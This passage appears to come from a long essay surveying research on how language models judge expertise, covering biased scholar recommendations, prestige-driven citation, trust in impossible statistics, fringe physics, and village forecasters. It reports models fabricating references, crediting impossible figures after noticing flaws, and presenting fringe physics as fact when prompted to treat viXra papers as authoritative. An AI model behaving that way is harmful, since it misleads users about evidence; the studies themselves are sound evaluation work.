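- people whose careers resembled that of a given person

The researchers sent each request three times a day for about a month. They checked the answers against OpenAlex, a public database of research, and the American Physical Society's publication records, which go back to 1893.

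Most models named real physicists more than 80% of the time in the first three tasks, but they were worse at meeting specific conditions. Fewer than 75% of the people they named had been active in the requested decade. Even the best model matched the requested career stage only a little over half the time. When the researchers asked for a paper by each expert in physics education, Gemma 2 9B gave the same non-existent reference for all of them.

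The models favoured senior physicists with many publications and citations. Physicists based in the United States made up 30% of the society's authors but more than half of the recommendations in every task. The models recommended too few Asian scientists and too many white ones, according to software that guesses ethnicity from names. The gender balance was closer to that of the society's authors, who are mostly men, although four of the six models named only men among the top five.

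The models' recommendations favour eminent people partly because some requests asked for them. Barolo and colleagues compared the recommendations with everyone who had published in the society's journals, and even a perfect list of the most influential physicists would be older and more cited than that group. Requests for early-career researchers are a fairer test, because eminence is no advantage there. Most of the models were less accurate on these than on requests for senior researchers.

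Some models made a cruder kind of association when asked for a physicist who resembled Kamala Harris, naming women of colour who were prominent in physics. Only Gemma responded with a question about what kind of resemblance the user meant.

Later audits covered more models and fields. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) sent 928,800 requests to 43 models across six disciplines and varied who was asking. The models named scientists from the asker's own country about 30 percentage points less often for askers in Ecuador than for those in Germany. A student in Ecuador would therefore have more trouble finding a local supervisor this way. Asking for ten names instead of one lowered the share of scientists from the right field by about 42 points. Larger models and reasoning models were more accurate, but their lists were not correspondingly more representative.

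In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) tested possible remedies on 22 models, again in physics. Asking for a diverse list increased diversity but produced more names that did not match a real physicist. Asking only for women lowered accuracy in the same way, but asking only for men did not. They tested web search on two Gemini models, where it kept accuracy high or improved it slightly but made the lists less diverse.

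The evidence on gender, ethnicity and country is mixed. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) asked models for 50 real scholars in fields such as machine learning and found no significant skew on any of the three compared with real data. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reviews earlier studies that found these biases to be weaker in models' suggestions than in human citations. It also reports a strong preference for highly cited papers.

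### Which papers models cite

*Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) measured that preference. The researchers removed the references from the introductions of 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest replacements without searching the web. About 64% of its suggestions existed. These had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors. A larger follow-up, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025), also found a consistent preference for highly cited papers.

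Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, repeated the exercise with six newer models and 1,746 papers on language technology. They removed one citing sentence at a time and asked the models to write a replacement, with references. The works the models cited had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those cited in the original sentences. The gap was especially clear for sentences expressing disagreement with earlier work, since the originals often cited recent and little-known papers.

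Authors contrasted their work with someone else's, or disputed it, in 19% of citing sentences, while the models also did this less often, in 11% to 17%. Where an author had been critical, the model's replacement was supportive in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases. Authors tended to cite people close to them in the network of co-authors, while the models cited people further away. A model might therefore be more likely than an author to cite a capable researcher from outside the author's network, but only if that researcher was already well known.

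A model may favour famous papers because they are easier to recall, rather than because it rates them as better. Without a search tool, it has to recall each reference from training, where a famous paper may appear in thousands of bibliographies. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) found that models also recall the co-authors of highly cited researchers more accurately. Uneven recall could exaggerate the measured gap too. Liu and colleagues could match only 39.5% to 81.9% of references to real publications, depending on the model, and had to drop the rest. If models make more mistakes when they cite obscure papers, many of those citations would be among the dropped references.

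*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested which papers models cite when neither recall nor prestige can guide them. The researchers gave 120 real papers on one machine-learning technique invented authors and random dates, and hid their venues and citation counts. Eleven models each wrote 120 short articles. For each article, a model could cite at most ten of 30 papers drawn at random from the set.

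The models still favoured certain papers. The twelve most-cited papers received 23% to 30% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice. Models from three developers favoured much the same papers. When eight human experts chose from 53 of the same sets, their choices were no more concentrated than random ones, but one person completed 41 of those sets, so this is weak evidence about experts in general.

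Hiding journal names would therefore not be enough to spread models' attention evenly. The models also share favourites, so when several recommend the same paper, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, as with Goldman's guru and his followers.

### When prestige is evidence and when it counts twice

A preference for prestigious work can be justified, because a good journal rejects some bad studies. Suppose a field has produced 100 sound studies and 100 unsound ones, and a selective journal published 60 of the sound studies and 20 of the unsound ones. Someone who knows only that a study appeared in this journal should be 75% confident that it is sound, since 60 of the journal's 80 studies are. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a model that ignored the journal's name would lose useful information.

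Now suppose that researchers cite papers largely because of where they appeared. In this journal, 60% of studies become highly cited, and elsewhere 10% do, whether they are sound or not. Across the whole field, 40 sound studies and 20 unsound ones are then highly cited, so a high citation count has a likelihood ratio of 2 on its own. A model that sees both the journal and the citations might multiply 3 by 2 and reach a confidence of 86%. But within the journal, 36 sound studies and 12 unsound ones are highly cited, which is still three to one. Writing J for publication in the journal and C for a high citation count, the correct calculation is

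$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid J, C)}{P(\text{unsound} \mid J, C)} = \frac{0.6}{0.2} \times \frac{P(C \mid J, \text{sound})}{P(C \mid J, \text{unsound})} = 3 \times \frac{0.6}{0.6} = 3$$

The citations therefore add no evidence. Real citations usually add some, because some researchers cite a study after checking or building on it. The right confidence would then be above 75%, by an amount that depends on how many of them did so. If researchers accept the references that models suggest, citation counts will also come to reflect the models' preferences.

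The value of prestige also depends on the question. In the example, the journal's name is evidence that a study is sound, but not that it answers a particular query. Jinadu and colleagues asked for the paper that best addressed each question, and they call it bias when prestige alone changes which paper is chosen. They would not object if the user had asked for highly cited work. Their charge is fair when a more relevant paper loses, but less convincing when two papers answer the question equally well and the venue breaks the tie. The researchers had no human ratings of relevance to tell these cases apart.

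Prestige can also reflect factors that have little to do with quality. Teich, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Citation inequity and gendered citation practices in contemporary physics*, used characteristics other than the authors' gender to predict how often physicists would cite each paper, and found that papers by women received fewer citations than predicted. *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) instead attributes the gap to the advantage of publishing first on a topic. On either account, a model that treats citations as a direct measure of quality would underrate some papers by women. Journal rank may not correct this, since Ross, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *The Leaky Pipeline in Physics Publishing*, found that women made up a smaller share of authors in the American Physical Society's more selective journals.

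Not having published in a prestigious venue is evidence only about people who might have done so. In the example, 40 sound studies and 80 unsound ones did not appear in the selective journal, so learning that a researcher's study is among them should lower confidence in it from 50% to 33%. A hill farmer never submits anything to a journal, whether right or wrong about fenced sheep, so the lack of a publication has a likelihood ratio of 1 and confidence in the farmer's claim should stay at 50%. A model that treated the farmer like a researcher whose study the journal had not published would wrongly lower its confidence to 33%.

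## Impossible statistics and fringe physics: claims that sound expert

A hill farmer, like most people at work, has no journal name or citation count to support a claim, but colleagues can still judge the claim by how the speaker presents it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested how much more weight a language model gives a claim when the speaker describes a method and includes precise figures, and whether it matters if the figures are possible.

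### One analyst against three other sources

Each trial was a workplace chat thread in which four sources estimated the same number and someone then asked the model for its own best estimate. In one thread, an investment firm wanted to know what share of a company's customers stayed. The sources were a senior partner, a bank, a business that bought from the company, and the firm's own analyst. The other threads were about the return on an advertising campaign and how common a disease was in a county.

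The researchers presented the analyst's estimate in six ways:

- with no explanation
- with a description of a suitable method
- with the same description and valid statistics
- with the same description and impossible statistics
- with technical jargon that didn't suit the task
- with the unsuitable jargon and some statistics

They measured how far a model relied on the analyst with an index:

$$SPI = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

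Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other three. The index is 0 if the model follows the others and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure. Suppose the partner says 85%, the bank 82% and the customer 80%, an average of 82.3%, while the analyst says 49%. In a thread like this, Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled on an estimate of 52% to 55%. An answer of 54% gives an index of

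$$\frac{54 - 82.3}{49 - 82.3} \approx 0.85$$

A model that gave all four sources equal weight would have answered 74%, for an index of 0.25.

### Why the figures could not be right

The analyst in that thread had studied 2,400 accounts and reported a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%, which is only 0.06 percentage points wide. A confidence interval shows how far an estimate might be off because it comes from a sample. For a share p measured in a simple random sample of n accounts, the 95% interval extends on each side by about

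$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.49 \times 0.51}{2400}} \approx 0.02$$

The interval should therefore have run from about 47% to 51%, 67 times as wide as the one the analyst reported. An interval only 0.06 points wide would require more than ten million accounts.

The flaw in the advertising thread was harder to spot. The analyst had compared seven areas that saw the campaign with seven that didn't, and reported a p-value of 0.00003. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the campaign had no effect. There are only 3,432 ways to divide 14 areas into two groups of seven, so a test that compares the real division with all the others can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003.

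In the disease thread, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between a wastewater model's estimates and clinical data. Pradhan and Goley calculate that measurement error limits such correlations to about 0.75. But they also cite published values as high as 0.87, so this limit can't be strict, and 0.97 is wildly implausible rather than impossible.

### How much the bad figures helped

Pradhan and Goley tested six models: Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a suitable method with valid statistics raised the index by an average of 0.445 compared with the unexplained estimate. Unsuitable technical jargon had little effect on the estimates.

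Impossible statistics raised the index about 74% as much as valid ones did. For example, if the index were 0.40 with a description of the method and 0.50 with valid statistics, it would be about 0.47 with impossible ones.

The results behind that average differ greatly between subjects. The table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on a model's answers, so 25% would be an equal share.

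| Model | Customers: method only | Customers: valid figures | Customers: impossible figures | Disease: method only | Disease: valid figures | Disease: implausible figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
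| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |

In the customer thread, the impossible interval gave the analyst almost no more influence with Opus, Sonnet or GPT-5.4 than offering no statistics at all. Pradhan and Goley would expect at least this of a rational reader. A stricter reader would also start to doubt the analyst's method, and Opus sometimes did. When the researchers asked which source it trusted least, Opus named the analyst 31% of the time when the interval was impossible and never when the figures were valid.

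In the disease thread, every model gave the analyst more influence when the correlation was implausible than when it was a valid 0.71. A higher correlation is normally a good sign, so a reader who doesn't know, or doesn't consider, how high a correlation can go would probably do the same.

Sources' interests, which Goldman considers useful evidence for a novice, also had little effect on the models. In some threads, a source's message revealed a possible conflict of interest, such as that the analyst had originally recommended the company. These disclosures changed the index by only 0.018 on average, and mentioning the senior partner's status had no overall effect.

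### Finding the flaw and trusting the source anyway

The researchers also showed models the analyst's claim on its own and asked them to review it for statistical problems. The models identified the impossible interval 95% to 100% of the time. Five of the six identified the implausible correlation in 75% to 97% of reviews, while GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%. None identified the impossible p-value more than 23% of the time.

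The advertising thread is weak evidence that models ignore what they know, because they mostly didn't recognise its flaw even when asked to look for one. The disease thread is much better evidence, because five models could usually explain what was wrong with the correlation, yet it still increased the analyst's influence.

The review was an easy test because a model asked to find problems is likely to report some. All six models also criticised every valid claim, so their reviews were informative only when they identified the specific flaw.

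In the threads, the models seldom mentioned the flaws in their reasoning. Sonnet questioned the impossible interval most often, in 29.4% of customer threads, but it still endorsed the analyst in 48% of those. In one, it wrote that "something seems off" and then gave the analyst's figure significant weight.

Telling the models to evaluate all sources critically made almost no difference. Telling them to check that each source's statistics were consistent lowered Sonnet's index by 0.15 for impossible figures and 0.17 for valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, because every model that became less trusting of impossible figures also became less trusting of valid ones.

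Two of the models, Opus and GPT-5.4, showed some real ability to distinguish impossible figures from valid ones when told to check them. The instruction to verify consistency lowered Opus's index by 0.24 for impossible figures but only 0.05 for valid ones. A checklist of the exact flaws to look for lowered GPT-5.4's index by 0.22 for impossible figures and 0.04 for valid ones. But the checklist made Qwen rely on the analyst more, whether the figures were valid or not, and in practice a user would seldom know which flaws to list.

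A developer could instead check the arithmetic in a separate step. A program that calculated the expected width of each confidence interval would reject an interval of 0.06 points and accept a realistic one, whatever else was in the thread. Pradhan and Goley did not test this, and it would catch only the flaws that somebody had written a check for.

### What the models represent, and when they learn it

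The researchers trained probes on the internal activity of Qwen and OLMo to find out what it encoded about the analyst's claim. When a probe trained on one subject was given a suitable method and a piece of unsuitable jargon from another, it ranked them correctly 83% of the time in Qwen and 92% in OLMo. For pairs of valid and impossible figures, the rates were 52% and 56%, close to chance.

Signs of whether the figures were valid were much clearer when the models saw the claim alone, but some remained in the threads. Within the customer thread, a probe could still distinguish OLMo's activity for the two kinds of interval almost perfectly. But the researchers couldn't find a signal for bad figures that carried over from one subject to another.

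OLMo's developers publish versions from successive stages of training, so the researchers could also look for the stage where the problem began. They compared versions after training on example answers, after preference tuning, and after each of two rounds of training on problems with checkable answers. The difference in the index between suitable methods and unsuitable jargon was 0.44, 0.39, 0.53 and 0.61, in that order. The difference between valid and impossible figures was 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.06.

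OLMo therefore already had this weakness before preference tuning. The later training made the model much better at recognising a suitable method but only slightly better at recognising bad figures. Pradhan and Goley suggest that models learn from published text to associate the language of research with reliability, but see too few impossible statistics there to learn to check the figures. They propose training on problems where some of the given information is wrong.

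Training can improve how models weigh evidence, at least within a field. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models the results of up to 16 biology experiments and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the true one higher about three-quarters of the time. But their probabilities were so poorly calibrated that their overall scores were no better than they would have been from always answering 50%.

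The researchers then trained a much smaller open model to give accurate probabilities. One version ranked the true hypothesis higher 82% of the time and was far better calibrated. When they left one of the three fields out of training, the model stayed fairly well calibrated in that field but lost much of its advantage in telling true hypotheses from false ones. Teaching a model to spot bad statistics in one subject might likewise do little to help it spot them in another.

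### People who say what they know plainly

These results suggest that models may underrate people who state what they know without research vocabulary. This is an inference, because Pradhan and Goley tested only an analyst. When they asked models to name the most credible source, the models chose the analyst 7% to 36% of the time if the analyst gave an estimate with no explanation, and 62% to 98% of the time if the estimate came with a suitable method. A shepherd who says only that fenced sheep lose condition is more like the analyst who gave no explanation. Models might find an official who described a survey more credible than the shepherd, even if the survey's figures were impossible.

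Part of the gap has an innocent explanation. A description of a method contains information, and someone who has examined 2,400 accounts deserves more weight than someone who gives no grounds. A shepherd can give grounds too, such as how many fenced flocks they have watched and what happened to those flocks. Researchers could separate the information from the style by giving models the same facts in a shepherd's words and in a scientist's.

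Vocabulary seems to matter in some settings. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) reports that models trusted a spiritual leader over a scientist on obscure New Age statements, but not when the text used the vocabulary of physics.

### How physicists learn what to ignore

Fringe physics presents the opposite problem, because its papers often read like expert work, yet experts ignore them. The sociologist Harry Collins, who developed the theory of expertise with Robert Evans, has studied gravitational-wave physicists since 1972. In 2010, a physicist he calls John Clapham sent him a paper arguing that LIGO, a billion-dollar project to detect ripples in space, could never work. Clapham was in a university physics department, and his paper looked professional and had appeared in a physics journal.

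In *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, Collins describes how ten gravitational-wave physicists reacted to the paper. None planned to study it further, but only one felt able to dismiss it on purely technical grounds. Others pointed out that Clapham mostly cited himself and a few obscure journals, or that attacks on relativity had been failing for decades. LIGO detected its first gravitational wave in 2015.

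Collins argues that outsiders can't easily use such clues. Eight of the ten physicists had never heard of the journal, but that is a clue only to someone who knows which journals a physicist should recognize. A physicist from another field looked Clapham up online and found no obvious warning signs.

Moderators at arXiv, the website where physicists post most of their new papers, rely on similar knowledge. Reyes-Galindo interviewed five of them for *Automating the Horae* (2016). They read very few submissions in full. They looked for familiar names, current topics and appropriate references, and had developed a feel for bad papers. They were also told to accept a paper if in doubt.

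Scientists who couldn't get their work onto arXiv founded an alternative archive, viXra, in 2009. According to Kelk and Devine (2012), viXra authors had a university affiliation 35% of the time, so a reader can't identify fringe work by credentials alone.

In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues apply this argument to language models. They say that scientists learn what to read and what not to by spending years among other specialists. Language models have had no such experience, so in their view a model that has read widely, including fringe science, may be worse placed to judge it.

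A political decision shows what can go wrong when someone has only the literature to go on. In 1999, South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, urged members of parliament to read the many online papers claiming that the HIV drug AZT was dangerous. Collins explains that by then almost all specialists agreed on giving such drugs briefly to pregnant women to protect their babies. The question still looked open to an outsider who counted papers.

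### How much of that knowledge is in the text

Some of what insiders know can be learned from text. *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo, 2017) examines the software that screens arXiv submissions by their vocabulary and style. The software had flagged 88% of the physics papers that it could process and that arXiv rejected over a year. It would have flagged Clapham's paper too.

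But the software did not flag a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, who founded the search for gravitational waves. His claims to have found them had lost nearly all support by about 1975. The paper would have deserved a Nobel Prize if it had been right, but when Collins asked around in the late 1990s, he couldn't find anyone in the field who had read it.

Neglect of this kind leaves little for a model to learn from. A lack of citations doesn't reveal it, because about 11% of published papers in one branch of theoretical physics had no citations other than self-citations. A high citation count can also mislead. The retracted 1998 paper that suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had 2,142 citations by August 2015.

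The physicists' habit of ignoring strange papers is sensible, even though it will sometimes make them wrong. One of them mentioned the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein". Suppose one such paper in 1,000 is right and each takes a week to check. A physicist would need about 19 years of full-time work to check all 1,000 and find the one that is right. Giving such papers little weight can be justified when errors are common and checking is slow, but the justification weakens if checking becomes much faster.

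### Eleven questions about physics

Collins, Grote and colleagues wanted to show how easily someone could make a model present fringe science as fact. Two physicists wrote 11 questions, six about gravitational waves and five about the fine-structure constant, and marked each answer out of ten for correctness. The fine-structure constant is close to 1/137 and describes the strength of electromagnetism. Physicists can measure it very precisely, but no accepted theory explains its value.

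The default GPT-5.1 scored between 6 and 10 on every question. Versions told to treat a set of viXra papers as authoritative scored between 0 and 2. When asked whether a formula could give the fine-structure constant, the default model answered that there were only speculative numerical matches, while the altered version answered that several formulas could. On gravitational waves, the altered version accepted that LIGO had detected something real but denied that it was a distortion of space and time.

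The altered versions of GPT-5.1 scored low because they did what they were told, much as a person would who had agreed to summarise ten papers without questioning them. Their scores therefore don't show that GPT-5.1 trusts fringe physicists. The default model, which had no such instructions, sided with the mainstream on all 11 questions. If anything, this suggests that ordinary training gives the mainstream view a high weight in physics.

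Collins and colleagues accept that models usually give the mainstream answer, and attribute this to the amount of mainstream science online. If so, a model could go wrong where the public discussion is lopsided or out of date, as it was over AZT. The 11 questions can't test this, because they cover well-established physics. The demonstration does show that you can't judge whether an answer is sound by how fluently it is written. The team members who weren't physicists said they couldn't have told good answers from bad ones without help.

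A smaller test is more revealing about unaltered models. The team asked several of them to write up an invented LIGO discovery, a merger between a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses. A neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two models noticed. None noticed that LIGO couldn't have detected such a heavy black hole. As with the analyst's statistics, the task assumed the figures were correct. The team doesn't report whether the same models would have found the errors if asked to look for them.

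### Checking instead of deferring

Experts and models defer largely because checking takes time and skill. In mathematics, that is changing fast. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 statement about the prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read.

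The Lean community confirmed the proof the next day. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists what they had to establish: that the formal statement matched the usual one, that the code ran, that it proved the statement, and that it didn't exploit a bug in Lean. None of these checks required trusting Alpöge or Claude. Quanta Magazine reported that Lean had also checked an earlier result from OpenAI's models, announced in September, on the equations that describe how fluids flow.

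Reputation can still affect which claims people check. People announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all are wrong. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) says this one was different because its author was a serious number theorist and a computer could check it. On the same day, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without the proof assistant Lean. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. As checking gets easier, the author's standing should matter less.

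A checked proof may also not help people understand why the result is true. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that the Lean version of another AI-generated proof "doesn't give me any understanding". Readers can be sure of the result and still need an expert, or a model, to explain it.

Checking the math could help people without credentials, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. The same is true of simpler calculations, such as the width of a confidence interval. But checking the math settles only part of most disputes. A computer can confirm that a fringe physicist's formula gives 137.036, the measured value of one divided by the fine-structure constant, without showing that the formula explains anything.

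Such a match may mean little. Suppose people try a million formulas whose results are scattered evenly between 100 and 200. On average, two will fall within 0.0001 of the measured value, and there is about an 86% chance that at least one will. A model can make this argument without being told whether the formula's author is a professor or a retired engineer.

No proof can establish whether fenced sheep lose condition, because that depends on how sheep behave. Someone has to fence them and watch, as the scientists in Cumbria eventually did, or ask people who already have.

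## Village forecasters and Indigenous knowledge: whether local experts earn trust by their record

People who have watched fenced sheep could point to their past successes if somebody had kept count. Goldman thinks such a record may be a novice's best evidence of whom to trust, but a local expert's record usually covers a narrow subject, such as the weather in one valley. A hearer has to decide how far beyond that subject to trust the expert. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Ruijia Guan tested how six language models make this decision, and whether it matters if the expert credits a spirit.

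### Two forecasters in a river village

Guan invented Harrow, a farming village where two men, Oren and Teo, each make a weekly yes-or-no forecast about the river, such as whether the ford will be too deep to cross on foot. Each prompt included a 20-week log of their forecasts and what the river did. One man was right in 18 weeks and the other in 10, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The models then judged explanations for eight events in the village, such as a fever that came every summer. Each event had a natural explanation and a spiritual one. For the fever, these were the goat pens on the east bank and the spirits of the burial ground there. In separate prompts, the better forecaster, the worse forecaster or nobody endorsed an explanation, and the models rated the chance that it was true from 0 to 100.

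The source contrast measures how much the record mattered:

$$D = C_{\text{strong}} - C_{\text{weak}}$$

Here $C_{\text{strong}}$ is the model's rating when the better forecaster endorses the explanation, and $C_{\text{weak}}$ is its rating when the worse one does. If a model rates the goat-pen explanation 60 when the better forecaster endorses it and 40 when the worse one does, D is 20.

The table shows the source contrasts. In the last two columns, the better forecaster also said how he made his forecasts.

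| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes | Natural causes, if he reads a measuring post | Natural causes, if he credits a river spirit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 19.2 | 14.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 22.9 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 11.5 | −4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 23.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 26.0 | 14.1 |
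| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | −2.2 | −13.1 |

All six models used the log to judge new river forecasts. Five also gave more weight to what the better forecaster said about natural causes, although he had no record of explaining fevers or cracked walls. The sixth, Llama, used the log almost only for forecasts. None of the models gave the log much weight on questions about spiritual causes.

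This is probably because the models either treated a river record as irrelevant to spirits or rated the spiritual explanations so implausible that nobody's endorsement could help. When nobody endorsed them, these explanations scored between 0 and 7.

A low starting point can't be the whole reason. If the better forecaster were right about causes 90% of the time, his word would have a likelihood ratio of 9 and would raise a claim's probability from 5% to 32%. The worse forecaster's word would leave it at 5%, so D would be 27. Sonnet started at about 5%, but its D was practically zero. Qwen started at exactly zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can change a probability of zero.

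### Crediting a spirit

In another version, Guan added one sentence in which the better forecaster said either that he read a marked post in the water every morning or that the river spirit showed him what would happen. The log stayed the same, but in every model the source contrast for natural causes was about 5 to 18 points lower with the spirit than with the post. Even for spiritual causes, the contrast was lower with the spirit in five models and only about one point higher in Qwen.

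Guan also tried a forecaster who relied on an "intuitive sense" of the river. Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek trusted him less than the man with the post but more than the man with the spirit, so they seem to have penalised the spirit in particular. Haiku and Qwen penalised intuition at least as much as the spirit, which suggests that they penalised any method nobody could check. That would disadvantage experts who learned by practice and can't say exactly how they know.

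Guan tested whether the models would trust the record more if spirits were plausible by telling them that they had lived in Harrow all their lives and that everyone there knew the river, the mill and the burial ground had spirits. Unendorsed spiritual explanations now scored between 26 and 63. Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5 still gave the record far more weight on natural causes (25 to 27 points) than on spiritual ones (5 to 9). DeepSeek showed a smaller gap. Qwen's gap disappeared (14.8 points for natural causes and 18.4 for spiritual ones), so its earlier result probably came from its starting point of zero. Llama again gave the record little weight on either.

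Sonnet's response depended on which source the better forecaster in this spirit-filled village gave for his forecasts. Its contrast for spiritual causes was 3.0 if he read the post and 14.4 if he credited the river spirit. This makes sense, because if spirits exist and one has been telling him about the river, his record is some evidence that he can learn from spirits. The other models didn't clearly show this difference. But most gave only one answer per prompt in this version, and all of them may have been playing the part of a villager instead of reasoning about what would follow if spirits existed.

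### How people judge similar testimony

The paper's other two studies compare models with people. In one, models trusted a spiritual leader over a scientist on New Age statements. People in the original international survey had found the scientist, a particle physicist, more credible, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale. Each model answered both as itself and in the role of individual survey participants, giving twelve sets of results. The spiritual leader scored higher than the scientist in ten sets and about the same in the other two.

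When Guan used words such as "entropy" and "decoherence" instead, the statements were just as meaningless, but the physicist scored higher in ten of the twelve sets, mainly because the spiritual leader's ratings fell. Guan's study covers only two roles and four statements, but if models treat other roles the same way, a farmer might lose credibility by using a scientist's vocabulary. The AIDS activists whom Collins and Evans describe, by contrast, gained credibility with researchers by learning that vocabulary.

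The remaining study tested what happens when a trusted expert can't explain a belief. People first rated their confidence in a scientific or religious belief whose mechanism they didn't know. They then imagined an expert who shared the belief but called the mechanism "a mystery". On a seven-point scale, their confidence fell by 1.13 points for scientific beliefs and 0.61 for religious ones. When models simulated the same people, the confidence ratings fell by 1.01 to 1.58 points for scientific beliefs but hardly changed for religious ones.

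The models therefore separated science from religion more sharply than people did. Guan suggests that they may have learned this from published writing, which often treats mystery as appropriate in religion and as a gap to fill in science. Developers may also have trained them to be respectful about faith. The experiments can't distinguish between these causes.

### When a wrong explanation should count against a forecaster

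A forecaster who credits a spirit invites listeners to believe that his forecasts are accurate, that his explanation is true and that his method will keep working. They can accept some of these claims and reject others. A log of his forecasts and their outcomes is direct evidence of accuracy but almost no evidence for the spirit, because he could have produced the same log by unconsciously noticing the clouds upstream.

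The explanation can still affect how accurate the hearer should expect the man to be, especially if his record is short. Suppose that a forecaster is either skilled, and right 90% of the time, or guessing, and right half the time. The hearer thinks that half of those who read a measuring post are skilled, but only one in ten of those who credit a spirit. After three correct forecasts in a row, the likelihood ratio in favour of skill is

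$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^3 \approx 5.8$$

The hearer should now be 85% confident that the man with the post is skilled, but only 39% confident about the man with the spirit. After 18 correct forecasts out of 20, the ratio is

$$\frac{0.9^{18} \times 0.1^{2}}{0.5^{20}} \approx 1{,}570$$

The two confidences are then 99.9% and 99.4%. The long record has made the explanation nearly irrelevant to next week's forecast.

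Someone who measures the river every morning may also observe goats and fevers carefully, and a belief in spirits could be a sign that someone attributes events to the wrong causes. It is therefore reasonable to trust the believer somewhat less about natural causes. GPT-5's negative contrast is harder to defend, because it means the model gave slightly more weight to the man who was right only half the time. With eight events, a difference that small could be chance.

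Guan reports the spirit's effect on judgements about causes, but doesn't report its effect on new river forecasts. If a model also gave the man's next forecast much less weight, it would be ignoring 20 weeks of direct evidence.

### Reading the rain in the stars

In late June, farmers in the high Andes of Peru and Bolivia look at the Pleiades star cluster before dawn. If the stars are bright, they expect early and plentiful rain some months later. If the stars are dim, they delay planting their potatoes. Sternlof (2000) reports in *Science And Folklore Converge In Andean Weather Forecasts Based On The Stars* that the practice is at least 400 years old and closely tied to the farmers' religious traditions. In some villages, people watch on the night of the festival of San Juan.

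The climate scientist Mark Cane heard about the practice from a guide in 1995 and suspected it was related to El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that often brings drought to the Andes. He worked with Ben Orlove, an anthropologist who had described the practice in 1979. According to NASA's *Stars, Clouds, Crops*, the team compared reports from 12 villages and data on crop yields with satellite measurements. They found that high, thin clouds, invisible from the ground, dim the stars in June before an El Niño brings a dry growing season.

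The farmers' forecasts worked reasonably well even though nobody knew about the clouds. The evidence that the clouds explain this success is less certain, since the main cloud dataset covered only 1983 to 1994. *Forecasting Andean rainfall and crop yield from the influence of El Nino* (2000) concludes that the method "may be based on" a simple sign of El Niño.

Knowing the true cause helps in judging when the method will fail. For instance, dust could also dim the stars without bringing a drought, though the researchers thought this unlikely, partly because dust storms are uncommon there in June. Someone who knew only the farmers' rule could not tell a misleading year from a normal one.

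### Farmers' forecasts against rain gauges

Most local forecasters combine many signs, such as the behaviour of ants, the direction of the wind or a halo around the moon, and researchers have begun to check how accurate their forecasts are. In *Advancing Climate Services Through Hybrid Precipitation Forecasts That Integrate Indigenous Knowledge*, Sutanto, Bosdijk and colleagues (2026) checked forecasts against four rain gauges in northern Ghana. Local forecasts were accurate 65% of the time, scientific forecasts 69%, and a machine-learning system that combined the two 92%.

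In a dry place, someone who never predicts rain will often be right, so accuracy can overstate a forecaster's skill. The researchers also used a score equal to the share of rainy days correctly forecast minus the share of dry days wrongly forecast as rainy. Someone who never predicted rain would score zero. Local forecasts scored 0.37, scientific forecasts 0.50 and the combination 0.79.

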